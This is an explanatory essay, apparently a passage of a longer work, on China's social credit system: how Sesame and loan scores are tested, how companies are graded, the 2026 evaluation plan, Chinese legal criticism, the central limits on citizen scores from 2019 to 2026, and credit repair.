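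Ant said it shared neither scores nor the underlying data with any third party, including the government, without the user's consent. Outsiders can't verify this, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist police and state security investigations, so the promise can't hold in every case. Still, Baihang's difficulty getting customer records from Ant is some evidence for the claim. If Ant had routinely given these records to the state, the central bank's own bureau would probably not have had such trouble getting them, although another agency could have received data that Baihang did not.

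### Testing a loan score

*Constructing Trustworthy and Safe Communities on a Blockchain-Enabled Social Credits System* (2018) defines credit scoring as a statistical way to predict the probability that a borrower will default or fall behind on payments. Suppose a lender's model gives everyone with a score between 650 and 699 a 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year. If the lender makes loans to 1,000 of these people and 20 default within the year, the prediction was right.

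The number will vary a little by chance. If the borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of this variation, is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) = √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

where *n* is the number of borrowers and *p* the predicted chance of default. About 95 times in 100, the lender should see between 11 and 29 defaults. With 25, it has no reason to worry. With 60, either the model is wrong or something has changed, such as a recession that hit many borrowers at once. The lender can also compare bands. If people with scores between 600 and 649 default less often than those above them, the score is ranking people the wrong way round.

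This test can't show whether the people the lender turned away would have repaid. The prediction also applies to the group and doesn't identify which 20 people won't repay, so a lender that refused the whole band would turn away 980 people who would have repaid.

Brussee writes that the data showed no statistically significant link between Sesame's measures and users' ability to repay loans. A likely explanation, from a news report reposted on LittleSis' *Sesame Credit and Alipay have/had a generic relationship*, is that past loan repayment is often a better guide to future default than whether someone returns a rental car. Banks still used the score, though the Bank of Beijing treated it only as supporting evidence.

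Ant's consumer lender, a separate company from Sesame, has published more encouraging figures. It lets borrowers upload evidence such as an electrician's or childcare worker's certificate when they ask for a higher credit limit. Those who got a higher limit had a markedly lower rate of bad loans than the average user, according to 财经网's *蚂蚁消金最新ESG报告* (2026). The lender had already chosen whom to approve, so this doesn't show that a certificate makes anyone more reliable. But a certificate is still useful for lending if it helps to identify people who repay.

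### What would test a score for sincerity?

A score for sincerity would have to capture those reasons. The 20 people who defaulted may include a woman who lost her job and a man who never meant to pay, but a loan score treats them alike. Some of the 980 who repaid may have done so only because they feared the courts. Even a perfect loan score would therefore miss most of what officials mean by *chengxin*.

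Suppose a city gives 1,000 residents a sincerity score of 700. To test the score, the city has to choose something these residents should do that residents with 600 points would not, and there is no obvious choice. It could check whether high scorers commit fewer offences the following year, which would properly test a score for obeying the law rather than for sincerity. If it used kept appointments or paid invoices instead, it would be testing a score for punctuality or for paying bills.

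Defenders of character scores could reply that psychologists measure traits nobody can observe directly. Psychologists look for many kinds of behaviour that rise and fall together. If people who pay their invoices also keep appointments, file honest tax returns and admit their mistakes, a single trait might explain the pattern, and a score could estimate it. A sincerity score is therefore testable in principle.

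However, it only works if these kinds of behaviour go together, and the 2014 plan offered no evidence that they do. Martin Chorzempa, a fellow at the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, doubts that they do. In the report on LittleSis, he calls trustworthiness "very context specific" and points out that a tax evader might always repay loans.

Even a strong pattern could have a cause other than honesty. People with savings and regular working hours find it easier to pay invoices, keep appointments and file their taxes on time. Unless the city compares people in similar circumstances, it cannot attribute the pattern to honesty, and it might be scoring residents on how comfortable their lives are.

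Lenders also have a reason to correct inaccurate scores, because they lose money on them, whereas a city office loses nothing when it underrates an honest resident. The resident can dispute a particular entry in the file, but has nothing like a repaid loan to prove the score itself wrong.

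## Grades for companies

Chinese officials grade companies on a far larger scale than they have ever scored residents. In 2026 the tax authorities alone graded 54.67 million businesses, while only a small minority of cities ever gave residents points. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2023) cites a MERICS finding that companies have been the government's main focus.

It is also easier to decide what a company's grade should measure than what a resident's sincerity score should measure. The law specifies how much tax a factory owes and what it may discharge into a river, and inspectors can check both.

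### Codes, records and lists

To grade a firm, officials must first know which records belong to it. Until 2015 many agencies issued their own numbers, so one company could have several. Since 1 October that year, agencies have used one number, the unified social credit code. Nineteen departments issue it to 36 kinds of body, from companies and self-employed traders to government offices. By September 2026 they had issued 333 million codes, and 208 million of the bodies given one still existed, according to 李 (2026), *统一社会信用代码制度实施11年 全国累计赋码主体数量3.33亿家*. A firm uses its code to open a bank account and pay taxes and social insurance.

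Agencies file fines, judgments and licences under this code and are supposed to send them to a central database, the National Credit Information Sharing Platform. They also rate firms. The tax authorities grade businesses each year on how they pay taxes and social insurance contributions, with A as the top grade. The NDRC's public credit evaluation covers a firm's record in all fields. The market regulator sorts firms by credit risk and publishes a monthly index of corporate credit. According to *10月中国企业信用指数稳步回升* (孔, 2026), the index rose by 2.41 points to 164.08 in October 2026, when fewer firms joined the regulator's list of abnormal operations and more left it.

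Regulators also keep blacklists for their own sectors, such as food and medicine. National agencies set the criteria, and their local branches decide which firms to list. Interesse reports in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that these lists are spreading in property, internet services, recruitment and energy. The state also publicly names firms that commit serious breaches in statistical reporting, and it revised the arrangements in October 2026, according to China.com.cn. Firms that regulators class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and the securities market. Regulators also blacklist these firms' legal representatives and the people directly responsible.

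Firms with good records can get onto red lists. The market regulator published a draft scheme for one in November 2026, described in 央视新闻's *24项激励举措 市场监管总局就企业守信激励工作征求意见* (2026). A firm would apply, and county, city and provincial officials would check its record. Any item on a list of negative records would disqualify it. Successful firms would get 24 kinds of benefit for three years, including easier food licensing and an advantage in competing for a national quality award.

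### What a grade changes

Grades affect inspections most directly. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to supervise highly graded firms less and low-graded firms more. Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, has written this into a regulation that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chongqing Daily (2026) reports that firms with an A will get fewer spot checks and can apply for permits before all their papers are ready, while inspectors will visit low-graded firms more often. If a firm disputes its grade, the agency has five working days to answer. The firm can then ask for a review, which must be completed within three more working days.

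In October 2026, the energy regulator proposed more detailed consequences for the electricity market, according to National Business Daily. Companies that trade there have to provide a financial guarantee that they will honour their contracts. Those with an A could give a smaller guarantee, much as Sesame's high scorers can rent without a deposit. Companies with a B would get ordinary treatment. Those with a C or D could lose access to simplified procedures and face more frequent checks that they still qualify to trade.

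Grades can also affect a firm's income. Lin and Milhaupt write that a higher score improves a firm's chances in public tenders and its access to finance, particularly if the firm is small or medium-sized. In March 2026 the State Council told regulators to consult grades when giving out subsidies and encouraged banks to ask highly graded firms for less collateral. Backer (2026) published the Chinese text with an English translation in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*.

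### One factory with four grades

A firm can hold several grades at once. For example, a dye works in Zhejiang province might pay its taxes on time and repay its loans, but spill dye into a river and receive a fine from the environmental authority.

| Who rates the dye works | What they look at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Taxes and social insurance contributions | A |
| Environmental regulator | The spill | C |
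| Provincial government | Records from many agencies | 765 out of 1,000, "average" |
| Private credit agency | Loans and unpaid bills | Low risk of default |

The provincial figure is based on the point values that Zhejiang published in 2020. A firm with no offences, awards or donations has 815 points. The dye works loses 30 for the accident and, if officials apply the full deduction, 90 for the fine. It gains 70 for official awards and red lists, close to the average for the province's listed companies.

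All four results can be correct because each measures something different. The tax office has no reason to consider pollution in the river, and a lender mainly wants to be repaid. But grades can also differ because an agency never received the record of the spill, or because it graded the dye works in January and won't grade it again until the next January. A customer who sees only the A from the tax office might wrongly assume the whole factory is well run.

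### The scores of Zhejiang's listed companies

Zhejiang is a rich coastal province with many private firms. By June 2021 its government had scored 3 million businesses, and it was the only provincial government that published the scores. Lin and Milhaupt collected the 1 July 2021 scores of all 531 companies headquartered in Zhejiang and listed on mainland China's main stock market.

| Component | Maximum | Average | What changes the score |
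|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | 79.5 | Blacklisted managers, managers who defy judgments, irregular operations |
| Finance and taxation | 195 | 189.6 | Unpaid debts, taxes and social insurance |
| Governance | 90 | 88.6 | Faulty products, safety and environmental accidents |
| Compliance | 450 | 436.0 | Penalties, crimes, unpaid judgments, blacklisting |
| Social responsibility | 185 | 70.8 | Red lists, awards, donations, volunteering |

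Firms start with full marks in the first four components and lose points for bad conduct, but in social responsibility they start at zero and earn points. The province rates a total of 850 or more "excellent", 800 to 849 "good", 750 to 799 "average", 700 to 749 "fair" and anything lower "poor".

The companies' average total score was 864, and 74 percent were rated excellent. Only 11 of the 531 were rated fair or poor, the two grades that bring closer supervision. Lin and Milhaupt suggest that listed companies in this province may be unusually good, or that the data may be bad. Either way, the grades were little help to inspectors choosing among these companies.

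Lin and Milhaupt then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how the score varies with one factor when the other measured factors stay the same. In simplified form, their equation was

*S* = *a* + *b* × *C* + (other factors) + *e*

where *S* is a firm's score, *a* a constant and *e* the part that the equation leaves unexplained. *C* is 1 if the firm has political connections and 0 if it does not, so *b* is the difference in points between connected and unconnected firms that are otherwise alike. The other factors included size, age, debt, profitability, state ownership, industry and city.

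They counted a firm as connected if its chief executive or any director had held a government or Party post at or above the third of six levels. Their data on executives' careers ended in March 2018, so this part of the study covered only the 414 companies that had listed by then. Just over half were connected.

Connected firms scored 10.5 points higher, with a standard error of 4.8 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points. This is a modest advantage, since scores typically varied by about 49 points, but it could still raise a firm's score from 845 to 855 and its grade from good to excellent.

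State-owned firms did not have significantly higher total scores once the other factors were included, and neither did firms that had written a role for the Party into their charters. More profitable firms did no better, nor did firms with more independent directors, a common sign of good corporate governance.

Firms with more debt scored lower, by about 5 points for each 0.1 rise in the leverage ratio, which measures how much of a firm's funding is debt. The 51-point drop that Lin and Milhaupt report is for a rise of one whole unit in the ratio, not for each 1 percent of leverage, as they mistakenly write. Larger firms scored higher, by about 7 points for each doubling of assets.

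Lin and Milhaupt conclude that connected firms score higher because of the social responsibility component, and they find no evidence that these firms obey the law better. Their breakdown of the 10.5-point advantage supports a weaker conclusion. Social responsibility accounts for 4.5 points, compliance for 4.7 and the other three components for 1.3. The social responsibility figure is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level, and the compliance figure is not significant even then.

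Connected firms probably score higher, but the study can't show why. They may win more awards, break fewer rules, or escape penalties when they break them. Connections may not be the cause, since a well-run company may attract both former officials and awards. Some directors may also have left between 2018 and 2021.

### Compliance and good works in one total

The point values raise a more basic problem than the advantage of connected firms, because a company that has broken rules can outscore one that hasn't. A company with no violations but no awards, red listings, donations or volunteers gets 815 points and is rated "good". It can get the 35 more points it needs to be "excellent" only from social responsibility. Another company with 150 points for social responsibility, the highest in the sample, could lose all 90 points for administrative penalties and still be excellent with 875, so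 an inspector who relied on the total would take it for the safer firm.

Lin and Milhaupt worry that firms will please local officials to raise their scores, though donations did not yet help much in 2021. By their figures, about 70 of the average company's 71 points for social responsibility came from red lists and awards, and less than one came from charity and volunteering. Apart from compliance, the province was therefore mostly scoring official approval. Some awards may recognise safe products or fair dealing, but a regulator would learn more from the product tests.

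Lin and Milhaupt also see possible benefits in a score that officials can easily change. Officials could use it to reward firms for reducing pollution, for example. But they could also reward support for whatever the Party currently favours, or inflate the scores of local companies.

The central government has since made the link between approval and grades more explicit. In November 2026 the NDRC and the central bank published a list of more than 200 incentives for people and organisations that agencies recognise as trustworthy, Xinhua reported. Some are discounts or services from airlines, banks and internet companies. The government offers others, including fewer inspections and extra points or a higher grade in public credit evaluations. Regulators also consult grades when they choose firms to commend, so an award can raise a firm's grade and help it win another award without anyone checking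 its products again.

### The 2026 plan for a unified evaluation

In their March 2025 opinions on social credit, the Party and the State Council asked for a system for evaluating companies' credit. The State Council General Office set out the details in a plan dated 29 March 2026. On 2 April, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) described the plan as recently released, so the "promulgation date" of 3 April in Lexis China's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026) can't be when the plan first appeared.

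The State Council wants to bring together two kinds of evaluation. Government agencies carry out *public* evaluations of how well a firm obeys laws and regulations, mainly for regulators. Credit bureaus, rating agencies and trade associations carry out *market* evaluations of the risk that a firm will default, mainly for lenders and business partners. This distinction separates two of the meanings that officials had combined under "credit" in 2014.

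The State Council kept the separate evaluations and connected them instead of ordering a single grade to replace them. The NDRC will give each firm an overall public grade, and each sector's regulator will include that grade in its own evaluation, with a weight it chooses. Public evaluations should normally use four grades, from A to D. Agencies must publish their evaluation rules and repeat the evaluations at least once a year. Credit bureaus can choose whether to include the public results in their ratings.

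A firm with an overall D can't get an A from any sector's regulator. If the NDRC gave the dye works a D, a regulator that had always found its products safe could no longer give it an A. This spreads the warning to every sector, but it also makes a sector grade a less exact guide to the firm's conduct in that sector. A customer who wants to know about product safety would need the inspection results as well as the grade.

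The NDRC sends its overall grades to ministries and local governments. Other agencies can get results through the central database if the agency that supplied the data agrees. Agencies publish results on Credit China and their own websites. Firms can look up their own grades and authorise others to do so, but the State Council did not specify how much other people can see without the firm's permission.

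Banks may use public grades to set interest rates and decide how much to lend. Online marketplaces may show highly graded sellers to more customers, and the State Council encouraged marketplaces to work together to restrict dishonest sellers across platforms. Private businesses decide whether to use the grades and are responsible for how they use them. Agencies may not use grades to shut firms out of a market unlawfully, protect local companies, or deny firms public services they are legally entitled to. Firms can dispute their grades, and agencies must regrade a firm after a negative record is removed, a process called credit repair.

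The plan's only deadline is the end of 2026, by which time ministries must find and clear up evaluations that local governments have run without following national rules for the sector. Where no national rules exist, local officials need the ministry's approval for their own. The State Council expects the wider system to form gradually.

### Why inspect some firms more than others?

When inspectors are scarce, grades can help them find more violations. Suppose a city has 10,000 factories and can inspect 1,000 of them a year. Of the 1,000 factories with low grades, 20 percent are breaking a safety rule, compared with 2 percent of the 9,000 with high grades. If the inspectors choose factories at random, they will visit about 100 low-graded factories and 900 high-graded ones and find about 38 violations. If they visit 700 low-graded factories and 300 high-graded ones instead, they will find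 about 146.

The 300 visits to high-graded factories remind the owners that an A does not excuse them from the rules, and also test the grades. If inspectors found as many breaches per visit among high-graded factories as among low-graded ones, the grades would be useless for deciding which factories to inspect.

Grades could also reduce the need for added penalties from other agencies. The dairy in the earlier example skipped its safety test because the expected fine was only half of what it saved. If a low grade raised its chance of getting caught from 25% to 60%, the expected fine would be 120,000 yuan, more than the 100,000 it saved. The fine would then be enough to deter the dairy without the loss of its loans as well.

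But more frequent inspections can keep a grade low. Suppose two factories each have a 10 percent chance of failing any inspection. The one inspected once a year has a 10 percent chance of a bad entry that year, while the one inspected four times has about a 34 percent chance. Regulators can correct for this by counting failures per inspection. Lin and Milhaupt leave open whether scores like Zhejiang's predict bankruptcies or scandals.

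### Do companies behave better?

Several research teams have studied official pilot schemes to see whether social credit changed companies' behaviour. They use a method called difference-in-differences. If pollution fell by 10 percent among firms in the pilots and by 6 percent among similar firms elsewhere, researchers using this method would attribute the extra 4 percentage points to the pilots.

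Cui, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that firms' environmental performance improved significantly under the pilots. They suggest that firms innovated more and got finance more easily, and that the authorities enforced environmental law more strictly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pilots reduced overinvestment, or spending on projects beyond what a company can put to good use. Another study of listed companies, *Can the improvement of the social credit environment enhance corporate ESG scores?*, reports higher ratings for environmental, social and governance performance, especially among state-owned firms.

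These results are encouraging, but a "significant" effect is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain, and it can still be small. The pilots combined many measures, so a firm may have polluted less because courts enforced environmental law more strictly, regardless of its own grade. The method also assumes that the two groups of firms would have followed similar trends without the pilots, which may not be true if officials chose places that were already improving.

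Some of the change may also be in what companies report. *Social credit system implementation and supply chain decision-making* (2026) finds that firms changed what they disclosed and how they organised their supply chains. Better disclosure is useful to investors and customers, but it can raise a company's environmental rating without reducing its pollution.

A more direct test of whether grades affect conduct would compare firms just above and just below a grade cutoff. Zhejiang companies with 848 and 852 points have nearly the same record but different grades, so a later difference in their conduct might come from the grade. Researchers would have to check that firms near the cutoff had not collected an extra award to get over it.

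The tax authorities take their own grades as evidence that businesses are improving. Of the 54.67 million businesses they graded in 2026, 47.11 million counted as creditworthy, 8.6 percent more than in 2025, according to *国家税务总局：2026年经营主体纳税缴费信用向好* (刘, 2026). About 7.88 million, or 14.4 percent of those graded, had an A, and 9.72 million had risen by at least one grade. Fan Yong, a dean at the Central University of Finance and Economics, said in China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026) that awareness of compliance was growing and that the system's incentives and penalties were increasingly evident.

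But the number of graded businesses grew by 9.9 percent, faster than the number of creditworthy ones, so the creditworthy share fell slightly, from about 87 percent to 86. Newly graded businesses could explain the fall even if older ones were improving.

The number of corrections is better evidence that businesses care about their grades. In 2026 about 18.15 million businesses, a third of those graded, corrected a fault and repaired their tax record. That was nearly 30 percent more than the year before. About one in five of these businesses rose a grade as a result. A correction can mean anything from filing a late form to paying a large overdue bill, so the total does not show how much more tax the state collected.

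## How Beijing limited citizen scores, 2019 to 2026

Regulators grade companies largely on whether they meet existing legal duties. Many of the penalties residents faced had no basis in law, and Chinese legal scholars objected to them for years before and after the central government began to limit them.

### What Chinese lawyers objected to

In April 2016 Fu Weigang warned in a newspaper article that credit reporting might turn into a "moral file" if officials kept widening it. Wang Xiuzhe (2021), a law professor at Liaoning University, discusses this warning in *Repositioning the Government's Role in Building the Social Credit System*. The Party had promised in 2012 to build honesty in government, commerce, society and the courts, but Wang writes that officials mostly built the parts of the system that regulate companies and citizens. The state collected people's information, evaluated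 it and punished them based on it. As this power grew, people's rights over their own information shrank.

In *The Road to the Rule of Law in Building the Social Credit System*, Peking University law professor Shen Kui (2019) made a broader argument. Shen accepts that the system can do some good, but argues that officials use it to enforce ordinary laws in the name of honesty, and often break five legal principles in doing so. In a hypothetical case, a city fines a commuter 50 yuan for eating on the underground and enters the fine in her credit file, and the housing office then refuses her a subsidised flat because of the entry.

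- Officials may act against people only where the law gives them the power to. If the city created the housing penalty in a policy notice, the law gave it no such power.
- The state must respect human rights, and few things that an office can withhold matter more than a home.
- An agency may not tie a decision to something unrelated, which lawyers call *improper linkage*. Eating on a train has nothing to do with needing a flat.
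- A penalty must be in proportion to the fault.
- Officials must treat people fairly. A richer passenger who pays the same fine and needs no subsidised flat loses only 50 yuan.

Shen Kui wanted the government to rethink the system's purpose, limit who may create penalties, and give people a way to challenge both the rules and the decisions. He expected these changes to be slow, because China was still building the rule of law needed to restrain the system.

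In *Research on the Administrative Joint Punishment of Dishonesty*, Shen Yilong (2019), then a doctoral student in Shanghai, thought joint punishment could prevent offences but needed strict legal limits. The travel ban on a judgment defaulter like Zhou, the workshop owner, pushes him to pay what he still owes, and it ends when he does. When regulators punish a firm jointly, the law has usually dealt with the offence already, and the other agencies add new obstacles. These can take many legal forms, from a formal penalty to an extra inspection, a refused licence or a lost subsidy, which makes them hard to control. A firm can contest a fine, for example, but may never learn why it failed to get a subsidy.

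*The Legal Theory and Limits of Actor Liability in Credit Punishment* (Fu Chuangyu, 2023) distinguishes penalties for an act from penalties aimed at the person. Ordinary administrative law mostly penalises the act, so a speeding driver pays a fine and faces no further penalty. Many credit penalties are aimed at the person, so officials also treat the driver as unreliable in other dealings. Fu would allow such penalties to prevent offences and protect major public interests, but only if penalties for the act don't prevent enough offences and the benefits justify the harm. A ban on someone who repeatedly adulterates food might pass this test, but taking away someone's flat over something as minor as a snack would not.

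The system also had defenders. Wang Wei (2021), a professor at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argued in *The Justification of Public Credit and How to Strengthen Its Legality* that the state has good reason to keep credit records on more than debts. But even he found the legal basis plainly insufficient, and he wanted a statute to specify which bodies may handle these records, what they are responsible for, and which penalties they may use.

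Peng (2024), in *Building a High-Trust Society*, argues that leaders conceived of social credit from the start as a comprehensive answer to a crisis of trust, and have been carrying out that plan step by step. This contradicts the common view that officials gradually stretched a commercial tool to cover everything. The moral language of 2001 supports Peng's account, though the detailed instructions of 2007 were almost entirely commercial. If Peng is right, the critics were asking the government to give up part of its original aim, which is harder than correcting a few overeager town governments. The legal debate became large enough for von Blomberg and Ahl (2024) to review it in *Debating the Legality of Social Credit Measures in China*.

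The pandemic brought the criticism into state media. Some cities blacklisted people who refused to wear a mask or take a test. The China Story records that in March 2020 Xinhua asked in a headline whether going without a mask in public counted as untrustworthiness, and warned against abuse of the system. In September it asked where the limits of credit punishment lay. Lockdowns also put firms at risk of being blacklisted for contracts they couldn't fulfill and loans they couldn't repay.

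### Rewards but not punishments

In July 2019, the NDRC set the first limit, saying that personal credit scores could be used to reward people for being trustworthy but not to punish them. Cities could still deduct points, but they could no longer penalize residents for a low score.

Whether a measure counts as a reward or a punishment depends on what people would have had without it. If every patient used to pay a hospital deposit and high scorers no longer do, low scorers are no worse off. But a minimum grade for teaching jobs, like Rongcheng's, takes away a chance that low scorers would otherwise have. A reward can also become a penalty over time. If nine in ten residents ride the buses free, the city may raise fares for the rest to cover the cost.

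Some cities were slow to follow. Meritown's officials were still adding deductions during the pandemic, and Rongcheng stopped joint punishment for low scores only in 2021, after the central government issued much more detailed instructions.

### The 2020 opinions and the lists of 2021

These instructions were the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions on Further Improving Systems for Restraining the Untrustworthy*, issued in December 2020. The General Office adopted several of the lawyers' principles. It told officials to punish people only in ways that are lawful, relevant to the breach and proportionate, not to punish small faults heavily, and to prevent "improper use or even abuse" of penalties. It also told them to consider international practice and to move cautiously on issues of public concern where opinion was divided.

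The opinions also limited what officials could record. An agency may treat a type of conduct as public credit information only if a law, a regulation or a policy document from the Party's central leadership or the State Council provides for it. The General Office ordered a national catalogue of this information, which the lead agencies would update regularly. In 2021 the authorities issued national lists of the data officials may record and the penalties they may impose.

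The lists limit both what officials can record and how they can punish people for it. An official can record eating on the underground only if it is in the catalogue or has another legal basis. Even if the entry is lawful, any penalty for it must be on the second list. The General Office also restricted blacklists to severe violations of laws and regulations. Local pilots that didn't comply faced abolition.

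Local legislatures can still provide the legal basis for a penalty, because "regulations" include the ones they pass. A determined city may therefore still be able to impose one, but its legislature must vote on it, which takes longer than issuing an office notice and is easier for the public to see. Central policy documents are a bigger loophole, since the Party leadership can use them to expand what the records cover without a vote in any legislature.

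### The draft law of 2022

A national law could have closed that gap. The NDRC and the central bank published a draft in November 2022 and invited comments until 14 December. It had 110 articles in 11 chapters, according to Huld's article for businesses, *Building China's Social Credit System*. The drafters kept the four areas of the 2014 plan and named 14 "key fields" for business, 11 for society and six for government.

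The draft would have let agencies shut companies out of a market or public tenders. Agencies could also have restricted an individual's employment, professional practice and purchases, and stopped people from leaving the country. They could have rewarded good records with simpler procedures and fewer inspections.

The draft's definitions were its weakest part. Its Chinese text defines breaking trust as a failure of integrity that a state body has recognised and confirmed in accordance with law. This specifies who decides, but not what residents must avoid doing. The draft defines credit information as information that can identify a person and their "credit status", but leaves "credit" undefined. The definition covers only individuals with full legal capacity, one of the few clear limits, which leaves out most children.

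Jeremy Daum called the draft a "Franken-law". Brussee wrote in The China Story that the NDRC seemed to have asked every government body for its thoughts and pasted them into one document. These criticisms are fair. The draft had a chapter on protecting rights, but a law can't protect people from the misuse of a concept it doesn't define. Passing it might even have made matters worse, because penalties that critics had called unlawful would have become lawful but no more proportionate.

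The draft then disappeared from public view. In June 2024 the NDRC published an action plan in which it promised to move ahead with the law and to continue work on points incentives for citizens.

### The 23 measures of March 2025

The next major limits came in the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council signed on 21 March and published ten days later. One of the 23 measures deals with individuals. Local governments and agencies with the capacity to evaluate people's credit may do so, but may use the results only as a reference for offering incentives. They may not include private information or "non-credit information".

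The opinions confirmed the NDRC's 2019 rule at a much higher level and also banned the use of private and non-credit information in scores. The ban on private information is useful, but the ban on non-credit information is unclear because the opinions do not define credit. A city could argue that volunteering shows good faith and is therefore credit information.

The two offices also set out what can authorise each step, and they demanded more for penalties that cost people their rights.

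| What officials want to do | What can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Record conduct as public credit information | A national law, an administrative or local regulation, or a central policy document |
| Set up a blacklist in a new field | The same |
| Impose a penalty that reduces rights or adds duties | A national law, or an administrative or local regulation |

A central policy document is no longer enough to take away someone's rights. Ministries must also publish formal rules on how people get onto and off their blacklists. Officials must assess any new credit policy before introducing it, to prevent overuse.

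The same opinions also call for wider use of credit records. They say that agencies should share data by default, that credit reports should replace certificates of a clean legal record, and that officials should use credit in running villages and neighbourhoods. The two offices also asked for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and people who publish their own news and commentary online. The State Council reported the NDRC's view that the system suffered from inconsistent rules and too little sharing, though the NDRC also promised to guard against collecting too much information.

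Backer reads the opinions as keeping the ambitions of 2014 but pursuing them more cautiously and through law. In 2016 the central government told officials to explore ways of managing individuals' scores, but in 2025 it allowed such scores only as a basis for rewards.

### How to clear a record

The 2025 opinions also put the NDRC in charge of a single procedure for people and firms to repair their credit records, and required agencies to lift the related penalties once a record has been repaired. The NDRC issued detailed measures on 20 November 2025, and they took effect on 1 April 2026. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains how the measures work for companies.

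| Level of record | Typical causes | How long it stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A warning or a small fine | Up to 3 months, or not at all |
| General | A large fine or confiscated gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | A lost licence, an order to close or a place on a blacklist | 1 to 3 years |

Ministries can set their own standards for their fields, which then take precedence.

Suppose the dye works in the earlier example received a large fine for its spill, and the record went public on 1 June. From 1 September, the factory can apply to have the record removed if it has paid the fine, fixed the fault and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It applies through the Credit China website, which forwards the application to the agency that issued the record. The website must reply within ten working days, or twenty in a complicated case. If the factory never applies, the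 record comes down automatically after a year.

Anyone who submits false documents gets a new record that stays up for three years and can't come down early. The original record can't be repaired during that time either.

Credit repair gives offenders a reason to put things right, which a permanent mark would not. But it also removes information. Once the dye works has dealt with its offence, a customer who looks it up in October may find a clean page only months after the spill and wrongly assume that there was no offence. The NDRC presumably tied the display period to the seriousness of the record because a short period suits a late form better than a poisoned river.

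### Still no law in December 2026

China had no social credit law in early December 2026, nearly six years after the 2014 plan's deadline for one. In January, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page on a website that tracks the Chinese legislature, still listed the law as not enacted. The legislature's 2026 work plan, revised in April, lists 15 bills already under review, 19 for a first reading, and many projects that need more preparation. The social credit law is not among them. The projects that need more preparation do include a law to reward and protect people who bravely step in to help others, which the Good Samaritan lawsuit had made people afraid to do.

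The legislature can add urgent bills to its plan, but the social credit law was not among the bills that Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) named from the August session or those that the legislature's spokesman announced on 30 October for the next session.

The bill to revise the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, at its second reading in August, included rules on the bankruptcy of individuals who share liability for a debt. Depending on the final wording, these rules might help some people on the courts' list who can't pay what a failed company owes.

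China has no national social credit law, so the limits on citizen scores rest mainly on policy documents. Lower officials have to follow these or risk trouble with their superiors. A resident whose city uses her score against her can complain that it has ignored central policy, but she has no national statute on social credit to cite in court. The government has done less to meet Shen Kui's demand for a way to challenge the rules than to meet his other demands.

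### What the limits changed

Local governments dropped much of what the critics had attacked. Starting in the early 2010s, some places had scored people on whether they quarrelled with neighbours or set off fireworks at forbidden times, and others had penalised eating on the underground. According to The China Story, local governments cancelled or quietly abandoned most such experiments after the 2020 opinions. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and shortened its list of scored acts. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody there cared about collecting points any more.

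Village schemes have been harder to limit. *Joint Responsibility in Building Rural Integrity* (Yin Zi, 2022) finds that they often tie family members together, so that one person's conduct affects the others' interests. Yin thinks this gets villagers to take part, because many already see the household as the unit that matters. But it also punishes people for what their relatives did. Yin also finds that some villages link unrelated matters, widen penalties without an adequate legal basis, and interfere with villagers' rights as members of the collective. A village committee writes its own rules and may never look at a national catalogue, so Yin wants officials to review these rules.

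Penalties for people with criminal convictions have also persisted. Li Lanying and He Jinyang (2024), of Xiamen University, argue in *Rule-of-Law Approach to Incidental Punitive Measures* that these penalties are increasingly overused. Minor crimes now make up a larger share of cases, so more people face credit penalties in addition to a light sentence. Li and He would exempt the most common minor crimes and consider the circumstances of each case. Their article appeared more than three years after the General Office told officials to make penalties fit the fault, which suggests that the instruction had limited effect on these penalties.

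Brussee argues that the courts' list survived because one institution runs it for one clear purpose. Its penalties, too, can be disproportionate. Courts listed some companies for failing to pay a fine of just 500 yuan, which barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

It is hard to tell how much of the change the central rules caused, because few residents joined the voluntary schemes and cities may have dropped their points for lack of use. If the rules were responsible, cities should have ended penalties but kept rewards, whereas both should have faded if officials had lost interest. Rongcheng's scheme is consistent with the rules having had an effect, since the city banned joint punishment based on scores while running more than 200 benefits. Schemes that cities abandoned altogether could have ended for either reason.

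A better answer would need a count, which researchers could make by comparing the rules in the 20 or so cities that had points schemes in 2019 with those cities' rules now. They would also need to check how people use the scores, since a minimum grade for a job can outlast a ban on punishment, as it did in Rongcheng. Job advertisements and subsidy forms are good sources because they are public and officials have to state in them who can apply.

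### How much software decides

Until at least 2023, people rather than AI decided who lost points and who went on a blacklist. Volunteers did the scoring in some early local schemes, and regulators added offenders to blacklists by hand. In Rongcheng, a staff of eight worked from other offices' documents.

Regulators have used prediction most extensively to supervise companies. Under *credit risk management*, they combine data into an index of how likely a company is to break the rules and how much harm it would do. For example, a small lapse at a medicine factory could be disastrous, while a firm that sells classical music poses little danger even if it ignores every regulation. The index determines how many random inspections a company gets, but it doesn't lead to formal punishment.

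Some trials of the index used poor evidence. One group of officials tried using social media comments about a company, which a competitor can easily fake. Others used the age of the company's legal representative and treated younger people as riskier. An inspector who distrusted a manager for being 28 would have to defend that view if asked, but an index that includes the same prejudice applies it to every young manager in the city, and the inspector may not know it is there.

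In a study published in October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, examined the use of AI to rate citizens. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) describes the study, drawing on a South China Morning Post report. Lin thinks AI could help agencies assess risks, anticipate people's needs and direct public money better. But ratings built from people's online and offline activity could be opaque and discriminatory, and bad data or a badly designed model would produce unfair results. Lin warns that without strict limits, a tool for managing risk could become one for watching behaviour.

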